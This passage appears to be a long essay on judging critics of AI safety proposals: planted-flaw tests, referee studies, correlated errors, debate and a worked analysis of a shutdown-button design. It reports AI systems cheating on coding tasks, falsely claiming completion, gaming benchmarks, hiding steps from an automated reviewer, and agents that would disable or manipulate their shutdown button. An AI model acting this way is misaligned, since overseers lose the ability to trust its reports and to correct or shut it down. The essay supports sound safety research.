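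A commenter on Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* doubts that the rule holds much beyond cipher design, and calls it "at best debatable" for AI alignment. With a cipher, "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result anyone can hope for. In other areas, people can demonstrate competence without breaking anything, for instance by proving that breaking a system would require solving a famously hard mathematical problem. Another commenter replies that people in computer security gain great prestige by breaking widely used systems. Both can be right. Someone who has never broken anything may be an excellent designer, but an assessor choosing a critic needs to know whether the critic finds flaws.

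Even an impressive record doesn't show what share of flawed designs a critic catches, because it usually leaves out the ones she missed. A critic who has broken ten designs may have examined 12 flawed ones and caught about 83% of them, or examined 200 and caught 5%. To measure her detection rate, the assessor has to test her on designs with known flaws.

### Plant flaws or use old designs

An assessor can test a critic by planting one fatal flaw in each of ten designs similar to the one under review. The assessor mixes these with unaltered designs and gives the critic as much time as she would have in a real review. The critic's objections to the unaltered designs, except any that turn out to be right, show how often she raises false alarms.

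Software testers call this defect seeding. In an example from Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding*, testers who find 15 of 20 planted bugs might assume that they have also found about 75% of the real ones. If they have found 30 real bugs, that assumption implies a total of about 40, with about ten still in the program.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a critic's detection rate. If she finds seven of ten planted flaws, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%. If her true rate were 35%, she would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding seven or more, and if it were 93%, she would have about the same chance of finding seven or fewer. If 5% of designs are sound, the chance that a design she passes is sound could be anywhere from 7% to 43%.

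A perfect score doesn't show that a critic is perfect either. If she finds all 20 of 20 planted flaws, the assessor can be 95% confident that her detection rate $d$ is at least 86%, because

$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05,$$

so a critic with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well. To show a rate of 99%, she would have to find 299 flaws in a row, and to show 99.99%, about 30,000. Planted flaws are therefore a cheap way to expose a weak critic, but nobody will plant enough of them to prove that a critic is reliable enough to approve a design whose failure would be catastrophic.

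Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. Somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the test covers only known kinds of flaw. Nobody could have planted SIKE's flaw in another design in 2015, because nobody had yet connected Kani's theorem with that kind of encryption. Changing a finished design may also make the text inconsistent, and a critic may notice the inconsistency without understanding the flaw.

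But the bias can go the other way. Andrews (2005) studied programs with known faults and concluded that faults people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The study used test cases to find faults, not people reading designs, but it suggests that the assessor should compare planted flaws with real ones before correcting the score in either direction.

Old proposals avoid part of the problem because their flaws are real. For example, the assessor could give a critic some of the proposals ARC rejected in its contest and compare her objections with ARC's counterexamples. She mustn't already know the answers, which rules out famous cases such as AIXI and SIKE. If the critic is an AI, the answers may be in its training data. The test also leaves out the hardest flaws, which nobody has found yet, so a critic's score is still likely to be too high.

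A third method is to have specialists work out the right answers for real documents. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each checked one trial report on nine points, such as whether its authors had switched the main outcome. Two specialists supplied the correct answers. With an online checklist, the beginners judged an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 under the journals' usual review process. Guessing by coin toss would average 4.5. The checklist helped with incomplete reporting, whose forms are easier to list in advance than the ways an AI design might fail.

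### How many errors referees find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference to how many they found.

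*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer was to receive three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

The reviewers caught some errors more often than others. They most often noticed biased randomisation, in which the way researchers assign patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it. An average detection rate can therefore hide that critics catch some kinds of flaw regularly and others hardly ever.

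The trial also tested whether training helps. According to *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier paper on the same trial, reviewers who attended a one-day workshop or received a self-taught course found about three major errors in the second paper, while untrained reviewers found about two. Six months after the training, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit.

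Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care and one of the reviewers in the study with eight weaknesses, has a good objection to such counts. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. They never asked. Reviewers may stop once they have found enough to condemn a paper, so the number of errors they list understates how often they recognise a bad one. In Schroter's trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper even though they had found few of its errors. (Nobody sent them a version without the planted errors, so some of them might have rejected that too.)

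But a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If she has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, her chance of noticing at least one is

$$1 - 0.71^{9} \approx 95\%.$$

An AI design may have only one fatal flaw, and she would have a 29% chance of finding it. If 5% of designs are sound, a design that passes her review would still have only a 7% chance of being sound. An assessor should therefore plant only one fatal flaw in each test design. This also answers Greenhalgh's objection, because a critic who stops after finding the only planted flaw hasn't skipped any others.

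*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers missed a central flaw in a made-up paper, which was that its results didn't support its conclusions.

Reviewers may also look less carefully when a result is positive. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers and two versions of a paper about a clinical trial. The versions were the same except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave the positive version higher scores for its methods. A critic who hopes an AI design will work may likewise review it less well than she reviewed test designs she had no feelings about.

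None of these figures applies directly to critics of AI designs. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked on it for months, while a medical referee reads a paper alone and usually unpaid, so a review team should do better. But a leading journal normally trusted these referees to judge such papers, and its editors might have overestimated how many flaws they would find. An assessor who relies on a critic's reputation could overestimate her detection rate just as badly.

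### Estimate what two critics missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies the same calculation to faults in software. This use began in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

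Suppose that one critic finds 12 flaws in a design and another, working separately, finds 10, with six flaws on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws, so she probably finds about half of all flaws. Her 10 are then about half of the total, which must be around 20. In general, if two critics find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

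Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that software teams can use such an estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again.

The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a design has ten easy flaws, which a critic has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which a critic has a 10% chance of finding. Two critics would each find about 12 flaws, with about 8.4 in common, nearly all easy. The formula gives a total of 17, which suggests that one or two flaws remain, but the critics have missed about 24 of the 40. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* notes that few studies have checked such estimates against the number of faults that actually remained.

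When neither critic finds a flaw, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. The design may be sound, or the critics may be bad at finding flaws, so an assessor needs their detection rate on other designs to interpret the result. The critics may still have found minor faults, such as undefined terms, and the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how thoroughly they read the design. But a critic who catches every undefined term may still miss a flaw in the central argument.

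### Critics can miss the same flaws

The calculation also assumes that the critics' mistakes are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a similar assumption about programmers. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority answer. This greatly improves reliability only if the versions seldom fail on the same input.

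Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

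The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Mathematically, this makes no difference for those angles, but the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees differ by less than 0.000005, so a program with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the two cases.

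About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves those that come from common misconceptions. Something similar could happen with AI designs, because the author has usually fixed the easily noticed flaws before outsiders see the design.

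The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because AI has made programs cheap to write, although AI systems can also make the same mistakes as each other.

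Shared mistakes can make a second critic almost worthless. Suppose that 5% of designs are sound and that each of two critics catches half of all fatal flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both of them miss a quarter of the flawed designs, and by the formula for a clean search, a design that passes both has a

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25} \approx 17\%$$

chance of being sound. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the chance is 10%, just as it was after one critic. With ten independent critics of this quality it would be 98%, but with ten who all miss the same flaws it would still be 10%.

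The assessor should therefore measure how often the second critic catches flaws that the first one missed. If she catches a fifth of them, the chance that the design is sound rises only from 10% to 12%. A weaker critic who catches only 30% of fatal flaws, but only ones the first critic misses, would raise it to 21%, which is more than an independent critic who catches half would. So someone from another field may be more useful than a second expert with the same training, even if she finds fewer flaws overall.

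### Is the design good or the critic weak?

Suppose the builder of Yudkowsky's password checker changes it so that every reply takes the same time, and a critic finds nothing wrong with the new version. The assessor can then give her the old version, which took about 10 nanoseconds longer to reply when the first character of a guess was right. If she finds that leak, her failure to find one in the new version is some evidence that the builder has fixed it. If she misses it, her verdict on the new version is no evidence that its timing is safe. This test works best when the broken design closely resembles the one she passed, because a critic who is good at finding one kind of flaw may miss another. For example, an expert at breaking ciphers may never have thought about how long a chip takes to answer.

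The critic should also be able to explain why each attack fails. If she says only "I timed the replies and saw no difference," she may have timed too few of them. A more informative explanation is "The program always compares all 20 characters, so a wrong first character doesn't make it stop early." Someone else can check that in the code. The assessor can also make the program stop at the first wrong character and see whether the attack then works. If it still fails, something else is stopping it, and the critic doesn't understand the design as well as she thought.

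Ideally, the critic writes down what she expects before she tries anything. If she predicts a difference of about 10 nanoseconds in the old version and none in the new one, and careful measurements agree, she probably understands how the machine leaks. An explanation given only afterwards is weaker evidence, because people can usually think of a reason for a result they already know. The prediction also has to be specific enough to be wrong, since even a critic who can't break anything could correctly predict that she will find no flaw.

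A critic might do all of this well and still know about only one kind of attack. For example, an expert on timing may overlook the chip's power consumption. To check for this, the assessor could give her a version of the chip that leaks the password through its power consumption, or ask someone who has broken such a chip before.

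## Allow for proposals made to look good, including those written by AI

Testing a critic on planted flaws or old designs shows how often the critic catches ordinary flaws. But the critic may do much worse on a proposal that someone has selected because it convinces critics.

Suppose 5% of ideas for a safe AI are sound, and a critic notices the fatal flaw in 90% of the others. If an author writes up his idea once and she finds nothing wrong, it has a 34% chance of being sound. Now suppose he gets an AI to write $n$ versions of the same idea, tries each on a program that judges exactly as the critic does, and submits one that passes. If she has an independent 10% chance of missing the flaw in each version, the author of a flawed idea will find a version she accepts with probability

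$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

The chance that the reviewer approves at least one version of a flawed idea is 65% for ten versions and 99.5% for fifty. Her approval therefore raises the chance that the idea is sound only from 5% to about 7% after ten versions, and leaves it at 5% after fifty. She is no worse at finding flaws, but the author has searched for a version whose flaw she misses.

A proposal can look better than it is without anyone intending to deceive. This happens slowly when researchers keep rewriting a rejected paper until a journal accepts it. It happens much faster when developers train an AI on reviewers' approval, because the training rewards whatever reviewers approve, including mistakes they don't notice.

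### The counting argument

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, published the post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argued that people could build an AI that is just good enough at alignment research and let it find better methods, instead of having to solve the alignment problem once and for all. People would still have to judge the AI's proposals, and much of the discussion under the post was about whether they could.

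The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that if you optimise for proposals that look promising to a reviewer, you also reward proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. There are $2^{10000}$ possible texts of 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters. Perhaps $2^{1000}$ of them are coherent English, $2^{200}$ of those look like promising alignment proposals, and $2^{100}$ of the promising ones are correct. A promising text picked at random is then correct with probability

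$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100} \approx 10^{-30}.$$

Closer review would help, but perhaps not enough. One guess, in a later comment, is that $2^{150}$ texts would still persuade Christiano after he had thought about them for five years. That would be $2^{50}$ persuasive texts, or about a million billion, for every correct one.

Christiano replied that the same count would apply to human authors, and would imply that almost everything convincing that people write about alignment is wrong, which he thought was only partly true. He preferred to imagine giving the work to sociopathic people and asking whether they would find it easier to do it well or to trick you. Tricking you is obviously easier if the review is short, but he thought doing good work would rapidly become easier in a long review where well-informed critics point out holes.

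The count is weak because no author picks texts at random. Let $g$ be the chance that an author produces a correct and convincing proposal, and $b$ the chance that the author produces a wrong but convincing one. The share of convincing proposals that are correct is then

$$\frac{g}{g+b},$$

and the number of possible texts doesn't matter. If a careful researcher has a 5% chance of the former and a 10% chance of the latter, a third of her convincing proposals are correct. Training an AI on approval may raise both $g$ and $b$, and the count can't tell us which will rise faster.

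Wentworth answered that people have evidence about human authors that they wouldn't have about an AI. A human author knows how she arrived at her proposal and can show others her reasoning, and a train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a finished text. An AI may think so differently from us that it would find it easier to invent a train of thought humans can read than to actually think that way. Another participant suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for approval. This should keep $b$ closer to its present level, though the AI could still have aims of its own.

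Wei Dai thought people were too easily convinced even by each other, and again pointed to cryptography. Christiano answered that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one. Dai replied with the example of AES, a widely trusted cipher. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher has to withstand, and nobody has proved AES secure even now. If Dai is right, recognising a good design is easy only after a field has done most of the work of learning how designs fail, and AI safety has not yet done that work.

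Leike accepted part of the objection, agreeing that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He doubted that unaided reviewers could reject all the bad ones, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first useful systems. He was more hopeful about reviewers with AI assistants that point out flaws people would miss. This approach requires only that people and AI together are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

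He also noted that mistakenly rejecting good proposals is acceptable, since the AI can write more. But reviewing more proposals gives reviewers more chances to accept a flawed one. Suppose 5% of proposals are sound and reviewers accept only 1% of those. For nine in ten accepted proposals to be sound, the reviewers must accept fewer than about 6 in 100,000 of the flawed ones.

### Some claims are harder to check than others

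How much we can trust reviewers depends on what they are reviewing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people check the results. The table's examples come from designs and safety cases discussed above.

| Kind of claim | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | They run experiments and test predictions | The reward model's errors have light tails |
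| Formal | They check a proof or calculation | The program never sends any reply except "Yep" or "Nope" |
| Conceptual | They think about it and argue | An AI needs stealth to cause severe harm |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about getting AI to do empirical and formal work, because scientists and mathematicians have a good record of judging it. Conceptual work is harder because nobody gets to see the answer afterwards. People can only think and argue about it, and in philosophy or futurism they often disagree for decades. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, although both were honest and human. An AI's proposal could be even harder to judge, because its author would not be human and might not be honest.

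Carlsmith points out that formal work has a conceptual part too, because somebody has to judge whether a formal definition captures the intended idea. He also regards a safety case as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk. Assessing an unbuilt design relies even more on conceptual work, because there is no system to experiment on.

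He expects AI to help with this too. Developers could first automate the empirical research and use it to test methods of review, for example by measuring whether AI assistants help people judge difficult arguments. They could then apply the best methods to conceptual claims. But a method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them.

### Why errors in AI-written research may get through

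Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) are less optimistic. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment of the next AI's safety even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. They give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes.

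One is the pressure of training on approval. Suppose a research assistant's work contains ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. On average they catch ten of the 20. Its developers then train the assistant on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes nine obvious errors but only one subtle one. The work now has half as many errors, but reviewers catch only

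$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9}{10} = 18\%$$

of them. The research has improved, and an assessor who still assumes a detection rate of 50% will trust it too much.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An AI testing whether another model schemes might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Copies of the same AI share training and tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers did too, even though they shared only the specification. AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the more results there are, the harder it is to see how they depend on each other. A solution for a superhuman AI may also depend on an argument that no person can follow.

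Some of this is speculation about future systems, but current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

An overall assessment can be wrong even when every result in it is sound. In one of their examples, an AI writes ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. To add numbers, suppose scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent results would multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and leave a chance of scheming of about 1 in 59,000. But if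 there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results therefore mean nothing, the chance of scheming is about

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{59{,}000} + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%.$$

Even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly, the total can still be wrong by a factor of about 3,000. An assessor could ask the AI to pick the few most important papers. That would make the connections easier to trace, but the assessor would then have to trust the AI's choice.

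In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because people may deploy a dangerous AI before anyone notices the error. Their argument is strongest where the first serious mistake can't be undone.

### What automated researchers have achieved

AI does much better when people can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small language models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with harmful requests. In the main experiments, five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

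Each problem had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result an agent's method closed on each benchmark, and the agent's score was the geometric mean of those fractions. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

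For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven of the problems that people worked on. The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and spent up to eight hours each on their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

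The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, built training data to imitate the benchmarks, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, so the true share would be 3% if the monitoring caught 80% of cases and 12% if it caught 20%.

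These results apply to problems that people had already defined and built tests for. Chen and colleagues contrast such problems with eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can settle whether a method works. Their agents found ways to make a model less deceptive on tests of deception, but nobody asked the agents whether a new design for a superhuman AI had a flaw that no test covers.

### AI critics and their false alarms

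If AI can write proposals faster than people can read them, people will want AI to review them too. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues published SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best system they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, while the others found almost none. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported matched a known one.

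At a rate of 6.1%, a person has to check about 16 objections to find one real error, which takes about eight hours if each check takes half an hour. Some of the other 15 may also be real errors that nobody had noticed, so the true rate could be higher. When the researchers ran a system eight times on the same papers, it rarely found the same errors again. Repeated runs may therefore find more errors, but they also produce more false alarms for people to check.

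OpenAI has released several stronger models since o3, so these figures don't measure how well a current system would do. They are still a reason for an assessor to count an AI critic's false alarms as well as the errors it finds.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Another way to use AI critics is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. When one gives a long argument, the other picks the step it thinks is wrong. They argue about that step and keep narrowing the dispute in the same way until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument.

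This works only if the honest debater can find the bad step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could prevent that with an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither side can tell where the mistake is. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which seems 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

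$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The honest debater can truthfully say that the argument is probably wrong. But if it has to name a bad step, it can only guess, and the step it picks will almost certainly be fine.

If the judge rejected every long argument that the opponent distrusts, even when the opponent can't name the mistake, a dishonest opponent could defeat the sound ones by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere. An assessor faces the same problem with a thousand-step safety argument in which critics have found no specific fault.

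Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator can answer the thousand-step argument by giving each step a 99.9% chance of being correct. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it can't find the mistake either.

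Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing than its opponent needs, but only under certain stability assumptions, which roughly require that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The thousand-step argument fails this condition because raising each step's probability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the whole argument's from 37% to 90%. The method therefore favours authors who can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and there may not always be one.

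Correlated evidence is still a problem. Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which argues that existing methods of this kind can't yet combine uncertain judgements that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a debate might get the probability of each paper's result right without revealing that all ten depend on one theory.

### When the author or the critic is an AI

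An assessor who receives an AI-written proposal should ask how many versions came before it and who or what chose between them. If the author can't say, approval from a critic the author could have imitated is only weak evidence that the proposal is sound. The assessor can keep another critic hidden from the author, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark. In the example with fifty versions, the first critic's approval left a 5% chance that the idea was sound. Approval from a hidden critic who catches only half of all fatal flaws, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first critic's, would raise that to 10%. The hidden critic can be used only once, because an author who revises the proposal to meet that critic's objections is starting to select for what that critic accepts.

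The critics also need a harder test than a simply planted flaw. The assessor can ask an AI to hide a flaw and make the surrounding argument as convincing as possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which one team uses an AI to conceal errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help. If a proposal was written by an AI that had a reason to be convincing, the assessor should use the detection rate from this harder test. Even that rate may be too high, because a later model may hide flaws better.

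Developers can also make AI-written work easier to check. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its results, and couldn't edit the description afterwards. A second AI rejected the paper if it didn't match the code. For a safety argument, the assessor can ask for a version with fewer steps and reject any step that no person can explain. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain most of the same information. A separate AI would try to predict the original findings from those studies alone. Poor predictions would show that the new studies had left out something important.

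An AI critic is most useful when it reports a specific flaw, because a person can check the flaw without trusting the critic. If it reports none, the assessor has to rely on its detection rate, which may be low for proposals by the same model or one with similar training. It is better to use a different model and measure how often it catches flaws that the author's own model misses. AI can also help check code and calculations, so people can spend less time on those and more on conceptual questions, such as whether the list of dangers is complete and whether a test measures what its name suggests.

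## A full assessment of one design: the shutdown button

Many safety arguments depend on people being able to switch an AI off. Utility indifference is a design meant to guarantee this by giving the AI no reason to care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. It is a good example to work through because it is defined exactly and critics have had more than ten years to look for flaws in it.

### The proposal

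In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to adjust the AI's goal so that it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful rebellion. The AI would then gain nothing by taking control of the detonator.

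Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the idea in a small model, with Yudkowsky and Armstrong as co-authors. An agent takes one action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. The programmers have written a normal goal $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal $U_S$, which rewards the agent for shutting down safely. They need to combine the two into a single goal that meets five requirements:

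1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A toy case shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 for completing its task and 0 for shutting down. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.3, and the agent can prevent the shutdown by disabling the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button.

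The programmers could give the agent a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. Leaving the button alone is then worth $7 + 0.3c$, so the agent still disables it if $c$ is below about 6.7. But if the agent can also force a press at a loss of 1, it will do so when $c$ is above about 11.4, perhaps by deliberately causing harm to alarm its programmers. Any reward between those figures works. If the loss from meddling is only 0.1, though, the reward has to be between about 9.7 and 10.1. The right amount also changes over time. If the agent wins a lottery, it can achieve more than before, so the original reward is too small.

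Utility indifference makes the payment depend on what the agent would otherwise have achieved:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's first action and $f(a)$ is the compensation. In the toy case the compensation is 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. Disabling it is still worth only 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

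The safety argument is that the agent neither gains nor loses by shutting down, so it won't press the button itself or stop its programmers from using it to shut down and correct the agent. Soares and colleagues used the model to learn how such designs fail. They didn't claim that this one works, and said they didn't expect to fit the button to a real agent. The assessment below treats the design as if a developer had proposed it for an AI more capable than its operators.

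### Feasibility

Nobody could add this formula to today's most capable AI systems, because they are trained neural networks without a written utility function. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a related method that people can build. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that operators can interrupt some reinforcement learners without teaching them to avoid interruption. Q-learning rates each situation by the best result it could reach from there, so an interruption doesn't lower the rating. Sarsa learns from what actually happened and might come to avoid places where people interrupt it, but a small change to the algorithm prevents this. *Utility indifference* points out that the method relies on the learner overlooking interruptions. Q-learning can't represent them, and Sarsa is easily altered to ignore them. An AI with a good general understanding of the world probably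 wouldn't overlook them.

The shutdown goal $U_S$ is also hard to write. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI that is constructing a building should do if somebody presses the button. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart could keep parts of the AI running for days.

Finally, the compensation has to be accurate. If a calculation error makes it 2 too low in the toy case, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and the agent will disable the button whenever doing so uses up less than 0.6 of utility. Armstrong noticed a worse problem, which arises if the AI becomes certain that somebody will press the button. The compensation then depends on a case with zero probability, and the formula divides zero by zero. He suggested linking the shutdown to a quantum measurement, whose probability would stay fixed.

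So the design isn't feasible for the AI it is supposed to control, and an approximate version would bring back some of the incentive to resist shutdown.

### Exploitation

With the compensation included, the agent expects the same value, $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$, whether or not somebody presses the button, so it maximises that value. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is sure nobody will press the button.

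An assessor can now look for the action that scores highest. Suppose that removing the button in the toy case adds 0.1 to the agent's score, perhaps because the agent can use the parts for its task. Removing the button is worth 10.1 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the agent removes it. The compensation took away the agent's reason to resist the button but gave it no reason to keep the button working.

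The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. In an example from the paper, the normal goal gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10 points. The agent would therefore give up as many as 5 points to build it, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

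This is harmless with a coin. But an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to behaving destructively whenever something goes wrong, so that people press the button for it. If people were likely to shut it down after news it considers very good, it would have a reason to change those people.

Outsiders can also exploit the design, so it fails this check badly. Somebody could offer the agent a bet that earns 0.01 if nobody presses the button and costs the agent's owners a million if somebody does. The agent would accept because the compensation makes up for any loss that follows a press.

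### Simplicity and understandability

The safety argument needs at least five assumptions. $U_S$ must describe a safe shutdown, the agent must calculate the compensation accurately and detect presses reliably, and the programmers must notice a problem in time. The fifth assumption is that an agent indifferent to its button will leave it in working order, but the saving of 0.1 shows that this is false.

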